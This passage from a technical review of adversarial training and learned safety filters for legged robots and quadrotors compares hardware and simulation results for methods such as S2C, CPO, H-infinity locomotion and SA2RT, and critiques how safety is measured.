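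Training through the filter is meant to teach the task policy to work with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a single robot, this doesn't reduce performance in the long run if the filter blocks only unsafe commands. Wu and colleagues extend the result to two-player games with perfect filters, which block every unsafe command and leave every safe one unchanged. If neither player can do better by changing strategy with the filters in place, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy without them, because the filters would already have allowed that strategy. The theorem doesn't cover a learned filter, which makes mistakes, or an opponent who is willing to barge into the robot.

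The filter also works differently from the gameplay filter, which switches between a gait and a fallback. S2C's filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the task policy proposed. Its critic, Q(x, u, d), estimates the lowest safety margin the robot will have from now on, with d now standing for the opponent's move, and V(x) is that estimate when both sides play their best. The filter accepts a command if:

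min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The function β returns a value no larger than its input. If β(r) = 0.9r and the robot can currently guarantee a margin of 10 cm, an acceptable command must still guarantee 9 cm, so the robot can approach its limit only gradually. Control engineers call V a control barrier function when it is used in this way. If a short search finds no acceptable command, the filter uses the learned fallback.

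The evidence for this type of filter under measured pushes comes from simulation. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a simulated Go2 stayed safe in all 50 trials against an adversary limited to 50 N, compared with 16% of trials without a filter and 38% with a filter that switched to the fallback at the last moment. The adversary was the same network that the barrier filter uses to predict the worst push, so the result is weak evidence of safety against a different adversary.

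### The rounds on the real robot

For the hardware test, Wu and colleagues put position trackers on the Go2 and the human. The robot's onboard computer ran the policy and filter 50 times a second. They tested each of five methods in ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender, for 100 rounds in all.

Each of the four baselines learned safety and the game together in a single network. Early termination ends a training episode at the first violation. The reward-penalty baseline subtracts points for each violation. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty weight to keep violations within a budget, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) enforces a budget at each network update.

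| Method | Attacking: safe rounds | Attacking: touchdowns | Defending: safe rounds | Defending: held until time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Early termination | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reward penalty | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CPO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

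S2C meets all three criteria. It trained its filter against a learned adversary, defined safety by an explicit failure set, and tested the robot against a human, a source of disturbance it had not seen because every opponent in training was a simulated robot. The robot violated the constraint in 3 of 20 rounds.

Wu and colleagues write that when the robot was attacking, safe rates fell to between 30% and 60% for early termination and the reward penalty, and to 20% for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the two baselines that are constrained policies in the strict sense, had the lowest safe rates in attack.

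Over both roles, the robot was safe in 17 of 20 rounds with S2C, 14 of 20 with early termination and 8 of 20 with the reward penalty. S2C's lead over early termination is much less certain than its lead over the reward penalty. Fisher's exact test shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between S2C and early termination about 45% of the time.

The same game was also played in simulation, with far more data: 31,200 games per method. S2C was safe in 87.9% of its games and early termination in 69.7%. The safe rate for early termination had a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points across five training runs, so a single trained network tested on a robot may do much better or worse than its method usually does.

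None of the four baselines had a safety filter on the real robot, so the hardware test cannot separate the benefit of having a filter from the benefit of training with one. In simulation, Wu and colleagues added S2C's filter to the finished baselines. In the attack-defence game, this raised CPO's safe rate from 46.9% to 71.4%, still well below S2C's. The early-termination baseline's safe rate barely changed, and its win rate dropped from 68.1% to 46.0%. These results support training with the filter, since a policy trained without it keeps outputting commands that the filter overrides. A hardware comparison with filtered baselines would have needed another 80 rounds.

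### CPO and safety through inaction

Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO in 2017. It works with an average cost budget d, like PPO-Lagrangian, but enforces it differently. At each update, CPO uses recent episodes to predict how a small change to the network would affect reward and cost, then solves approximately:

maximise predicted reward subject to predicted cost ≤ d and distance(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

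The distance measures how differently the two policies act. The limit δ keeps the new policy within a "trust region", because predictions from the old policy's episodes become unreliable once the policy changes a lot. If the budget is 0.05 violations per game and the current policy averages 0.04, the constraint rules out an update predicted to add 0.03, even if it would lead to more touchdowns. The predictions are estimates, so the budget holds only approximately.

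The average also depends on the opponent. Wu and colleagues trained CPO on the same schedule as S2C, so it played against simulated quadrupeds that were learning the same game. It never trained against a person or against the adversary used to train S2C's filter, whose only objective was to make the robot fail. A policy that collides in 5% of games against robots that keep their distance may collide in most games against someone who steps into its path.

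This explanation is plausible, but the hardware test can't confirm it. CPO was already unsafe in more than half of its games in the simulated tournament, where it met opponents trained by other methods. Wu and colleagues don't report its cost budget or its average cost at the end of training. It may have stayed within the budget against its training partners and exceeded it against new opponents, or it may never have met the budget at all. They tried additional settings for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so the poor result is not simply due to one careless choice. Even so, the ten unsafe attacks can't be counted as ten cases where a satisfied constraint failed to transfer to hardware.

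In defence, CPO had the only perfect safe rate in the study but lost all ten rounds to the human. Wu and colleagues describe the robot as passively crossing the field, unable to contest the attacker at close range. A cost budget allows this behaviour because a robot that keeps away from the opponent has a cost of zero, and only the reward encourages it to do anything else.

Over both roles, CPO was safe in 10 of 20 rounds, and the reward penalty and PPO-Lagrangian in 8 each. CPO would therefore rank third of five by safe rate, although it lost every round. Because a violation ends the round as a loss, the columns for touchdowns and successful holds count only rounds that were both safe and successful. By that measure, S2C won 14 of 20 rounds, early termination 11, the reward penalty 7, PPO-Lagrangian 3 and CPO none.

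Ten safe rounds of avoiding the opponent are little evidence of how the robot would behave in close encounters, because it had so few of them. CPO's attacking policy, which had to get past the human, violated the constraint every time. Avoidance is still sometimes the right behavior, since most pedestrians want a delivery robot to get out of their way.

### Jumping a gap

*Winning a Won Game*, also from September 2026, provides the clearest measurement of safety through inaction. In simulation, Donggeon David Oh, Duy Nguyen and colleagues required a Go2 to cross a 25 cm gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards, which they call a strict reach-avoid-stay task. Their baseline was a reach-avoid filter, which allows a fall after landing, and they built another filter that does not.

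Training the new filter takes two steps. First, a "stay" critic learns which states on the far side let the robot remain there safely indefinitely, whatever the adversary does. A "reach" critic then learns how to get into one of those states, and it treats any other arrival on the far side as a failure. For example, a robot that touches down nose first and already tipping over has failed, even though it reached the far side. The filter therefore has to prepare for the landing before the robot takes off.

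The task policy only walks towards the far side. The safety filter produces the crouch, the jump and the recovery by changing the policy's commands.

The simulated adversary could respond to the robot's command with a push of up to 30 N, in any direction and anywhere on the torso. Each filter ran in 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Filter (simulation only) | Safe | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
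|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The avoid-only and strict filters had nearly the same safe rate, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, but the avoid-only filter almost never got the robot across. With the reach-avoid filter, the robot crossed about as often as with the strict one, but in roughly a quarter of all episodes it crossed and then failed. The strict filter still failed in 13.1% of episodes, even though the pushes stayed within the bound. Oh and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the task achievable from almost every state where it is possible, but the proof assumes exact values, and they acknowledge that it doesn't automatically extend to the learned networks.

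Oh and colleagues demonstrate the jump on hardware with a sequence of images in which a real Go2 crouches, jumps the gap, lands and stays upright. They don't give the number of attempts, ran no baseline on the robot, and report no pushes during the jump. The policy was trained against an adversary under an explicit constraint, but the hardware test doesn't go beyond the training bound. The test shows that the behaviour can transfer to a real robot, though all the percentages come from simulation.

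### Unknown obstacles and an oiled floor

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, counted many more hardware runs. Their work is independent of the group around Duy Nguyen and Haimin Hu, who co-wrote *MAGICS*, the S2C study and the gap study. Their filter keeps a Unitree Go1 from hitting obstacles it has never seen, whatever gait or planner it uses. The failure set contains only collisions, so the constraint does not cover falls.

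Their training did include a worst-case disturbance, though no second network learned to produce it. Lin and colleagues treat the walking robot as a simple car with a position, a heading θ, a forward speed v and a turning rate w:

rate of change of x = v cos θ + d₁
rate of change of y = v sin θ + d₂
rate of change of θ = w + d₃

The disturbances d₁, d₂ and d₃ represent all errors in the car model, such as those caused by slipping feet or a gait that tracks commands poorly. The model has only three state variables, so the safety game can be solved numerically on a grid of 600,000 points. This was done for 1,000 random layouts of one to ten round obstacles, and each layout had its own disturbance limit, up to 1 m/s in position and 2 rad/s in heading. A network then learned to predict the solution from a laser scan, the robot's position and heading, and the disturbance limit.

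Unlike a learned adversary, a grid solution finds the worst disturbance up to the accuracy of the grid, but it requires a much cruder model of the robot. The drift limit has to cover the difference between this model and the real robot. Lin and colleagues estimate the limit while the robot walks by comparing its actual position with the position the car model predicted 2 seconds earlier. If the model predicted 2 m of progress and the robot moved 1.4 m, the drift was 0.3 m/s. They discard the most extreme fifth of recent drift estimates and set the limit to the average of the rest plus two standard deviations. They also subtract 0.49 m from the network's predicted safety margin, because on validation data the network overestimated the margin by more than that in at most 1% of cases.

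On the real robot, they tested five combinations of planner and gait in a maze of walls and round obstacles, with ten runs for each. They then repeated the test with an oil-soaked tarp on the floor just before the first obstacle. Adding up the five combinations gives these totals:

| Floor | Filter | Reached the goal | Collided | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 19 of 50 | 31 | 0 |
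| Normal | Lin and colleagues' filter | 47 of 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Oiled | None | 2 of 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Oiled | Lin and colleagues' filter | 40 of 50 | 9 | 1 |

Two of the five combinations use a naive planner that heads straight for the goal and were bound to crash without a filter, so the comparison is fairer without them. On the normal floor, the other three reached the goal in 19 of 30 runs without the filter and 29 of 30 with it. On the oiled floor, they reached it in 2 of 30 runs without the filter and 25 of 30 with it. The effect on oil is large and appears with every gait and planner, which makes this one of the strongest hardware results for a filter designed against a worst case.

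The study combines a worst-case disturbance in training, an explicit constraint and a hardware test with walls, which were absent from the training layouts. It is unclear whether the oil's effect exceeded the training bound, because Lin and colleagues don't report how fast the robot drifted on the tarp.

They also compared their filter with the one from *Agile But Safe*, a 2024 system that pairs a fast learned policy with its own safety filter. Using that policy on the normal floor, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with the original filter and in all 10 with the new one. On oil, it succeeded in 2 runs with the original filter, which cannot detect that the floor has changed, and in 8 with the new one. However, the new filter was active 64% of the time on the normal floor, and the robot's average speed in successful runs there was 0.94 m/s, compared with 1.59 m/s with the original filter.

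Lin and colleagues attribute part of this conservatism to treating every modelling error as an adversary. In cluttered places, the large drift limit can make the robot stall. For narrow corridors, they had to make the filter ignore laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot and drop the 0.49 m correction, so those runs used a less cautious filter than the counted ones. They explain the remaining collisions partly by drift above the estimated limit and partly by delay. When a robot steps onto oil, its estimate takes time to reflect the change, and the robot can hit the wall in the meantime.

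Several of their most striking tests are demonstrations without a count of trials. After someone kicked the robot on a slippery floor, the filter steered it away from an obstacle. The filter also kept the robot from hitting a pillar while a person repeatedly tried to crash it by remote control, and it avoided a box that someone put down in front of the robot as it moved at about 2 m/s.

### What a person adds and takes away

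In a rope-pulling test, a person decides how hard to pull and the robot only has to stay upright. In a game, a human opponent can look for a weakness and return to it. The opponent can feint left and go right once the robot shifts its weight, or lure it towards the edge of the field. The danger depends on the sequence and timing of these moves, so peak force can't describe it. The robot also has to stay in bounds and avoid causing a collision, which a rope test can't check.

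Wu and colleagues measured the human's peak speed and acceleration to show how hard each policy had to work. In attack, the human's peak speed averaged 2.14 m/s against S2C and 0.74 m/s against PPO-Lagrangian. If the human was trying equally hard each time, S2C achieved its higher safe rate in a tougher test. But the human's speed depends partly on the robot's behaviour. Someone defending against a robot that falls over or leaves the field has little reason to run, and a round that ends early leaves less time to reach a high speed. Unlike the force of a pull, the human's speed can't be set in advance and kept the same for every method.

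No one can repeat a round against a human exactly. Replaying a recording of the human's movements to a second policy wouldn't help, because those movements were reactions to the first robot. People also learn, so a policy that plays last meets a more practised opponent. Wu and colleagues don't report the order of the rounds or whether the human knew which policy was running. Randomising the order, hiding the policy's identity and using several people would address much of this with little extra work. A second Go2 running a fixed opponent policy would make the test more repeatable, since it would respond to the robot without learning between rounds, but it wouldn't show how the robot copes with a person.

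## Legged robots trained against learned pushes and attacks

Most groups that train legged robots against a learned adversary have still tested real robots with kicks, shoves and rough ground, even though kicks, like rounds against a person, are hard to repeat. Their policies also lack the separate safety layer that the Princeton filters provide. A single network learns to earn reward while the adversary disturbs it, and training enforces no limit on any safety quantity. Bending a joint too far or overloading a motor reduces the policy's reward, and a fall usually ends the episode. An observer can check only whether the robot stayed on its feet, so falls serve as a proxy for every other kind of violation.

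### H-infinity locomotion control

Legged robots usually learn to resist pushes by training against random ones. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes much of the training, because pushes that are too strong early on can ruin the learning and pushes that are too weak later teach the robot little. They replaced the random pushes with a disturber, a network that receives the robot's state and chooses a three-dimensional force with a magnitude of at most 100 N.

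They divide the reward into two parts. Task rewards cover following the commanded speed, keeping the body level and holding the right height. Auxiliary rewards encourage smooth movement and respect for the robot's physical limits. The cost C at each step is the highest possible task reward minus the task reward the robot earned. The disturber's objective is:

maximise E[Σ γ^t (C_t − η‖d_t‖)]

‖d_t‖ is the strength of the push, γ is a discount factor, and η is the penalty per newton. If η is 0.01, a 20 N push that leads to a cost of 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while an 80 N push that leads to a cost of 0.9 scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The disturber therefore learns to push at moments when a small force does a lot of damage, such as when two feet are in the air.

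The same price appears in the bound that the walking policy has to meet over a long run:

Σ E[C_t − η‖d_t‖] < 0

The total loss of performance must stay below η times the total force. With η at 0.01, a steady 50 N push may reduce performance by at most 0.5 per step on average. This limit is related to the H-infinity gain but uses the loss and force themselves instead of their squares.

As with the squared version, a robot can fall under a strong enough push and still satisfy this bound. Long and colleagues assume that the cost has a maximum. If that maximum were 0.9, a robot lying on its side under a steady 100 N push would satisfy the bound. Under a 1 N push, the bound limits the average cost to 0.01, which a robot on rough ground would probably exceed even without being pushed. The bound is therefore informative only for a middle range of forces.

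To train the policy, Long and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a network in small steps, and add a constraint to each update. Requiring the robot to meet the bound at every instant would be impractical, so they relax it:

H = E[η‖d‖ − C + V(s) − V(s′)] > 0

V(s) is the expected future cost from the current state, and V(s′) is the same quantity one step later. If a 60 N push hits the robot and its cost at that step is 0.8, it exceeds the allowance of 0.6 by 0.2. But if a recovery step lowers the expected future cost from 5.0 to 4.7, the total becomes 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the robot meets the relaxed constraint. Without the V(s) − V(s′) term, training would discourage recovery steps that briefly hurt speed tracking.

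The policy maximises the PPO objective plus λH. The weight λ rises when H is negative and falls when it is positive, as it does for an average cost budget. Long and colleagues prove that the long-run bound holds if the relaxed inequality holds in every state the robot visits. Training enforces the inequality only on average over a batch of simulated steps, so the proof does not guarantee that the trained network meets the bound.

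Their measured results come from simulation, with 32 runs per evaluation. When they removed the H-infinity constraint and kept the disturber, the policy failed immediately on every terrain. They also froze each finished policy and trained a new disturber against it. The other policies fell at the first attack, while theirs withstood many. The gameplay filter failed this demanding test. Under 150 N pushes, 50% stronger than the training bound, their policy followed its commands better than the baseline did.

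Long and colleagues ran the four-legged policy on a Unitree Aliengo. The robot climbed stairs and high platforms, crossed slopes and slippery surfaces, and stayed up while people kicked it and pulled on its trunk and legs. A second policy, trained against forces of at most 50 N, kept a smaller Unitree A1 upright on its hind legs through pushes and collisions with heavy objects. They do not report the forces applied in these tests, the objects' weights, the number of attempts, any hardware result for the baseline, or any joint, torque or contact measurements from the robots.

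It is therefore impossible to tell whether any kick was stronger than the training bound. The pulls on the legs may have been a new kind of disturbance, since the sudden pushes in simulation acted on the trunk. The study uses an adversary and a real robot, but its only explicit constraint is on lost performance.

A kick test also provides little evidence of the adversary's contribution when nobody kicks a baseline. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a Unitree Go1 with random forces of up to 60 N along each horizontal axis and no adversary, and their paper, *PA-LOCO*, also pictures the robot being kicked in a grass field.

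### Attacks on a finished controller

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained adversaries to cause failures in finished controllers for the ANYmal quadruped. Their main target was a controller that had run in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition held in tunnels and caves. The controller had a strong reputation and rarely failed in the field.

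The adversary could disturb this controller in three ways. It could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s and the commanded turning rate by up to 0.5 rad/s. It could add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw. It could also push on the feet with up to 15 N, about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so the orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

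The adversary received −1 for every step in which the robot had not fallen over or hit something with its base. It also received small bonuses for tilting the robot, shaking it and driving its joint torques above a soft limit. Shi and colleagues penalised abrupt changes because, without the penalty, the adversary flipped between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

They first tried reversing the walking policy's reward, but the resulting adversary failed to topple the robot. A fall gives a reward of zero from then on, while walking badly keeps adding penalties, so the adversary does better by keeping the robot up and making it walk badly. The worst conditions for reward were therefore not the worst for safety. Long and colleagues' disturber seeks poor speed tracking and posture, so it may also miss the pushes most likely to cause a fall.

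With the better objective, no single type of attack succeeded in simulation within these limits, but every combination of two did. A controller could therefore pass separate tests of pushes, sensor errors and commands but fail when two of them occur together.

### What the real ANYmal reproduced

Shi and colleagues left the forces out of the hardware test because nobody can apply a chosen sequence of forces to the feet of a walking robot. They sent the real ANYmal only the false commands and false orientation readings. Because these exist in software, the researchers knew the exact size of the disturbance at every step, which isn't possible when a robot is pulled with a rope or kicked.

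When the experimenters limited the orientation error to 2°, the attack failed in simulation and on the real robot. At 3°, the robot lost its balance in both. They stopped the hardware test just before the robot hit the ground, so that result depends on a person's judgment that it was falling. An error of this size is realistic, since motion capture showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was at times off by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor.

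They then fine-tuned the controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned attack 5% of the time. A higher share might have made the robot too cautious. They trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned controller, which could introduce orientation errors with limits ranging from 0.1° to 5°. None of these adversaries toppled the robot, in simulation or on hardware, even while an operator disturbed the real robot by hand. In a separate test on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original controller but coped under the fine-tuned one.

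The adversary used for fine-tuning could add at most 3°, so the 5° test exceeded its range by a known amount. Few other hardware results from adversarial training of legged robots meet this standard. The result is still weak evidence of reliability, because Shi and colleagues list one outcome for each error limit and don't give the number of runs. The hardware attacks also took place on flat ground, which rules out a strategy seen in simulation, where an adversary that received terrain data turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before toppling it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

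They recorded the real robot's joint movements during the attack to compare them with the simulation, but did not use these records to check joint or torque limits.

### Force directions left out of the first attack

Another of their experiments shows why a failed re-attack does not prove that a controller is robust. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, with a simpler controller walking the robot forwards at 0.4 m/s. The adversary could push on the body with up to 100 N along each axis, but sideways in only one direction. It toppled the robot, and Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the controller on these pushes. They then trained a second adversary that could push sideways in both directions, and it toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first adversary could not.

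They also tried this with a controller whose random training pushes all came from within 45° of the robot's forward or backward direction. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the robot resisted those pushes but still fell when pushed to the right. A second round of attack and fine-tuning largely fixed that too. Adversarial training fixed the weaknesses the adversary could find, which depended on the designer's settings.

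The learned adversary made the robot fall every time, while four standard push tests, using random or maximum forces within the same 100 N range, caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

People did little better than random pushes at toppling the simulated robot. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try, using joysticks to control pushes of up to 100 N and false commands. Three succeeded, and in their successful attacks the robot survived for averages of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds against a learned adversary limited to similar information and speed. A person standing next to a real robot can push much harder than 100 N and can feel how it responds, so the comparison doesn't carry over directly to hardware tests. But it does suggest that a few shoves in a laboratory are a poor way to find the worst case.

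### Selective attacks on a humanoid

In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar attack to the Unitree G1 humanoid and train against it repeatedly, a method they call SA2RT (selective adversarial attack for robust training). Their 2025 paper, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, describes an earlier version and explains the attack more fully.

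The adversary never pushes the robot directly. It corrupts what the policy receives and what the motors do:

- It adds errors to the robot's readings of its own motion and joints.
- It scales and shifts the elevation map, a grid of 121 ground heights that the robot builds with a laser scanner.
- It adds errors to the joint positions that the policy requests.
- It changes the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers and scales the motor torques.

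In a second task, the robot copies recorded human movements, and the adversary does not attack the elevation map. The adversary earns reward for falls, tilt, fast rotation and vertical movement of the body.

SA2RT's "attack budget" is a limit on the adversary. It has nothing to do with how many unsafe steps the robot may take. At each step, a switch b_t is 1 if the adversary attacks and 0 if it waits, and the budget requires:

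Σ b_t ≤ N

N is the largest number of attacked steps in an episode, and separate bounds limit the size of each attack. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace the hard limit N with a penalty λ for every attacked step, so a larger λ means fewer attacks. When a simulated robot walked from flat ground to stairs, the adversary did nothing on the flat part, then attacked a few times as the robot prepared to climb and made it fall.

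The budget exists because constant attacks can make a policy too cautious. In simulation, policies trained against an adversary that attacked at every step walked worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with domain randomization. The penalty also needs tuning, since performance improved as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then declined as λ rose to 10 and the adversary almost stopped attacking.

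In simulation, policies trained with domain randomization succeeded 0% of the time against the learned adversary, while adversarially trained policies succeeded 95.7% of the time. Both types of training used the same limits on the size of disturbances. However, the adversarially trained policies had trained against the same kind of adversary used in this test, so the result is better evidence of randomization's weakness than of safety in general.

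### The 40% gain on real terrain

The main result comes from hardware tests in which Zhang and colleagues had the real G1 cross five types of terrain, once with the domain randomization policy and once with the adversarially trained one.

| Terrain | Randomized, 2025 | Adversarial, 2025 | Randomized, 2026 | Adversarial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 47% | 84% |
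| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 82% | 95% |
| Average | 64% | 90% | 65.4% | 90.4% |

The 2026 paper states that the method improves the success rate by 40%. The average success rate rose from 65.4% to 90.4%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or about 38% in relative terms. For someone worried about falls, the rate of failed crossings is more useful, and it fell from 34.6% to 9.6%, a factor of more than three.

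The number of trials in the 2026 paper is unclear because its description and results don't match. The paper describes five groups of ten trials on each terrain. If each of those 50 trials either succeeded or failed, every success rate would be an even percentage, because each trial counts for 2 percentage points. However, five of the ten figures are odd. Zhang and colleagues may have run more trials or scored some of them differently. The 2025 figures are consistent with 20 trials each and are convincing on their own, with 64 successes in 100 trials against 90 in 100. Most of that gap comes from the slopes and stairs. On gravel, sand and grass, the difference was only three or four crossings out of 20, which could easily be chance on any one terrain.

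The results also fit how the two policies were trained. Thin ridges where two terrains met were hard to detect in the elevation map, and the robot with the randomized policy often tripped over them. The other policy had trained with an adversary that falsified the map at the worst moments, so it had practised walking when the map was wrong.

Gravel, sand and grass were probably new kinds of terrain for the robot, since Zhang and colleagues evaluated it in simulation on flat ground, slopes, stairs and uneven blocks. They didn't measure the disturbances on hardware, so it is unknown whether the real sensor or motor errors exceeded the adversary's limits. They also ran no hardware test with an adversary that attacked constantly, so the crossings support adversarial training over randomization but don't show whether the adversary's budget helped.

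In the other hardware test, the G1 had to follow a 120-second dance. It lost its balance after 65 seconds when trained with domain randomization, but finished when trained with SA2RT, with 32% lower joint-tracking error. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of attempts, so this is best read as a demonstration. They compared the logged joint angles with the dance, not with the joints' limits.

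### Two more robots with learned adversaries

Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues built TopA, a 20 kg biped whose linkages couple the knee and ankle on each leg (*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, 2025). Their adversary alters the commanded speed and the robot's reading of the direction of gravity, and pushes on the robot's feet. The policy first trains alone for 1,000 iterations. The adversary and the policy then alternate, training for 200 iterations each, and repeat this cycle five times.

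Maslennikov and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training in simulation by pushing steadily on the robot's torso with up to 30 N for up to 10 seconds. The robot stayed up for 9.71 seconds on average with adversarial training and 8.48 seconds without it. A policy trained on a simplified model of the legs lasted 4.77 seconds, so modeling the legs accurately mattered more than adding the adversary. The 10-second limit may hide part of the adversary's benefit, since a robot that could have stood longer still scores 10. The real TopA walked over varied terrain and operated for long periods around people, but the comparisons of force and torque come from simulation.

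Humanoids that pull, carry and lean on things face steady forces as well as sudden ones. *HAFO* (2025) combines adversarial training of the upper body with forces that increase during training. In tests separate from the hardware work, constant forces and one-second pushes came from eight directions and grew until the robot lost its balance. The HAFO policy withstood more force than the baseline in most directions. A real Unitree G1 also completed several tasks that involved external forces. This shows that the policy transferred to hardware, but not how much force would make the real robot fall or how close its motors came to their limits.

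*ADP* (2026), short for adversarial dynamics priors, trains a humanoid. Like adversarial motion priors, it involves no adversary that chooses disturbances. It reports the impulse (force multiplied by time) that the robot survives in 80% of attempts, which was 115.5 N·s for its policy. This measure is useful because it depends much less on a single lucky run than a maximum does. The repeated pushes on the real robot are only a qualitative demonstration.

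Better measurement on hardware is possible and inexpensive. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), experimenters pulled on a real humanoid through a force gauge, ten times per condition. When they pulled on its hand with 20 to 40 N, two baselines stayed up in 1 and 5 of 10 trials, and the main method stayed up in all 10. The main method also stayed up in all 10 trials at 50 to 70 N. When they pulled on the torso, the baselines each stayed up in 8 trials and the main method in 10, and the researchers chose not to base their main claim on such small differences. None of the adversarially trained robots in this section has a comparable table of measured pushes.

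### Whether staying upright shows that a constraint held

If the constraint is only that the robot must not fall, a trial in which it stays up is direct evidence that the policy met the constraint in that trial. But researchers define failure differently. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which studies attacks on a simulated ANYmal, counts any contact between the ground and a part other than a foot. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, a simulated Go2 fails when any monitored corner of its torso drops below 10 cm. A kicked robot that touches the ground with one knee and recovers would fail under the first definition but might pass under the second, and a person watching would probably call the trial a success. Safe rates from different laboratories are therefore comparable only if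 they use the same definition of failure, which descriptions such as "resists kicks" don't provide.

If the constraint limits joint angles, motor torques or contact forces, staying upright is weak evidence that the policy satisfies it, and may even be a sign that it doesn't. Recovering from a hard push often requires a fast step and a large torque, so a policy that overloads a knee to stay up will do better in a push test than one that stays within the limit and falls.

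The training objectives make this a realistic concern. TopA's reward includes a penalty of 0.001 for each newton-metre above a motor's torque limit, so exceeding the limit by 20 N·m reduces the reward by 0.02 per step. Following the commanded speed adds up to 3.0 per step. The policy therefore has almost no incentive to sacrifice balance to protect a motor. The penalty on joint angles is much larger, at 0.5 for exceeding a limit by 0.1 radians, but the policy can still exceed the limit if doing so increases its total reward.

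Long and colleagues' method has a subtler version of the same problem. Its cost C covers speed, posture and height, while the auxiliary rewards cover the robot's physical limits. When strong pushes cause the robot to violate the bound, λ rises, and training gives the task more weight relative to those limits. Training may therefore weaken the protection of the hardware when the disturbances are worst.

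In simulation, Shi and colleagues changed the adversary's reward to produce three different failures in a legged robot. One attack made the robot fall, another made its base hit its own front leg, and a third drove a knee motor past its torque limit. They list all three as events that could damage a real robot or force it to stop, but a count of falls could miss the last two.

Falls and overloads tend to occur together, because a robot that is losing its balance makes violent corrections. When Shi and colleagues removed the adversary's bonus for high torques, it took 720 training iterations to learn to topple the robot, compared with 240 with the bonus. This suggests that pushing the motors towards their limits helps cause a fall, so a robot that never comes close to falling probably spends less time near its torque limits. Motor drivers also usually cap the torque, so a robot that survives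 undamaged has probably stayed within its hard limits. But designers normally set a constraint below the hard limit to reduce wear and leave a margin, and surviving a push doesn't show whether the robot stayed within that constraint.

Average torque can't show whether a controller stays within its torque limits, which exist to prevent spikes. After fine-tuning, the average joint torque of Shi and colleagues' controller changed by between −1.76 and +0.42 N·m, depending on the terrain. That is reassuring about energy use and heat, but a 50 N·m spike lasting one time step in a hundred raises the average by only 0.5 N·m.

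For an H-infinity bound, the kicked Aliengo's survival is no evidence at all, because Long and colleagues report no force for the kicks.

The number of falls is best treated as a lower bound on the number of violations. A robot that fell almost certainly broke some limit on contact or posture, but one that stayed up may still have broken limits on its joints and motors. Researchers could detect most of these other violations without new equipment. The policies already read joint positions and velocities dozens of times a second, and the robots' controllers already compute the torques. If researchers saved these numbers during each push and reported the peaks next to the limits, the same trial could test several constraints.

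## Quadrotors in wind

A walking robot can widen its stance when shoved, but a quadrotor can resist a gust only with its propellers. It has to tilt so that its thrust opposes the wind, and its motors limit that thrust. Wind is easy to simulate, which makes it a natural disturbance for an adversary to use in training. However, the clearest case of a real quadrotor flying a controller trained against an adversary tested extra weight, not wind. The controllers that researchers have flown in front of fans were trained with random wind and no adversary.

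### A limit on the adversary's effect

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) try to keep a strong adversary from ruining training, a problem that Lee and Lee also describe. Toppling an inverted pendulum is much easier to learn than balancing one, and if the adversary wins every episode, the controller has no successes to learn from. Zhai, Luo and colleagues therefore constrain both players with an inequality from H-infinity control, the theory behind the bound that Long and colleagues used for legged robots.

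The aim is to keep the total effect of the disturbances in proportion to their total size:

Σ E‖r_t‖ ≤ λ² Σ E‖ω_t‖

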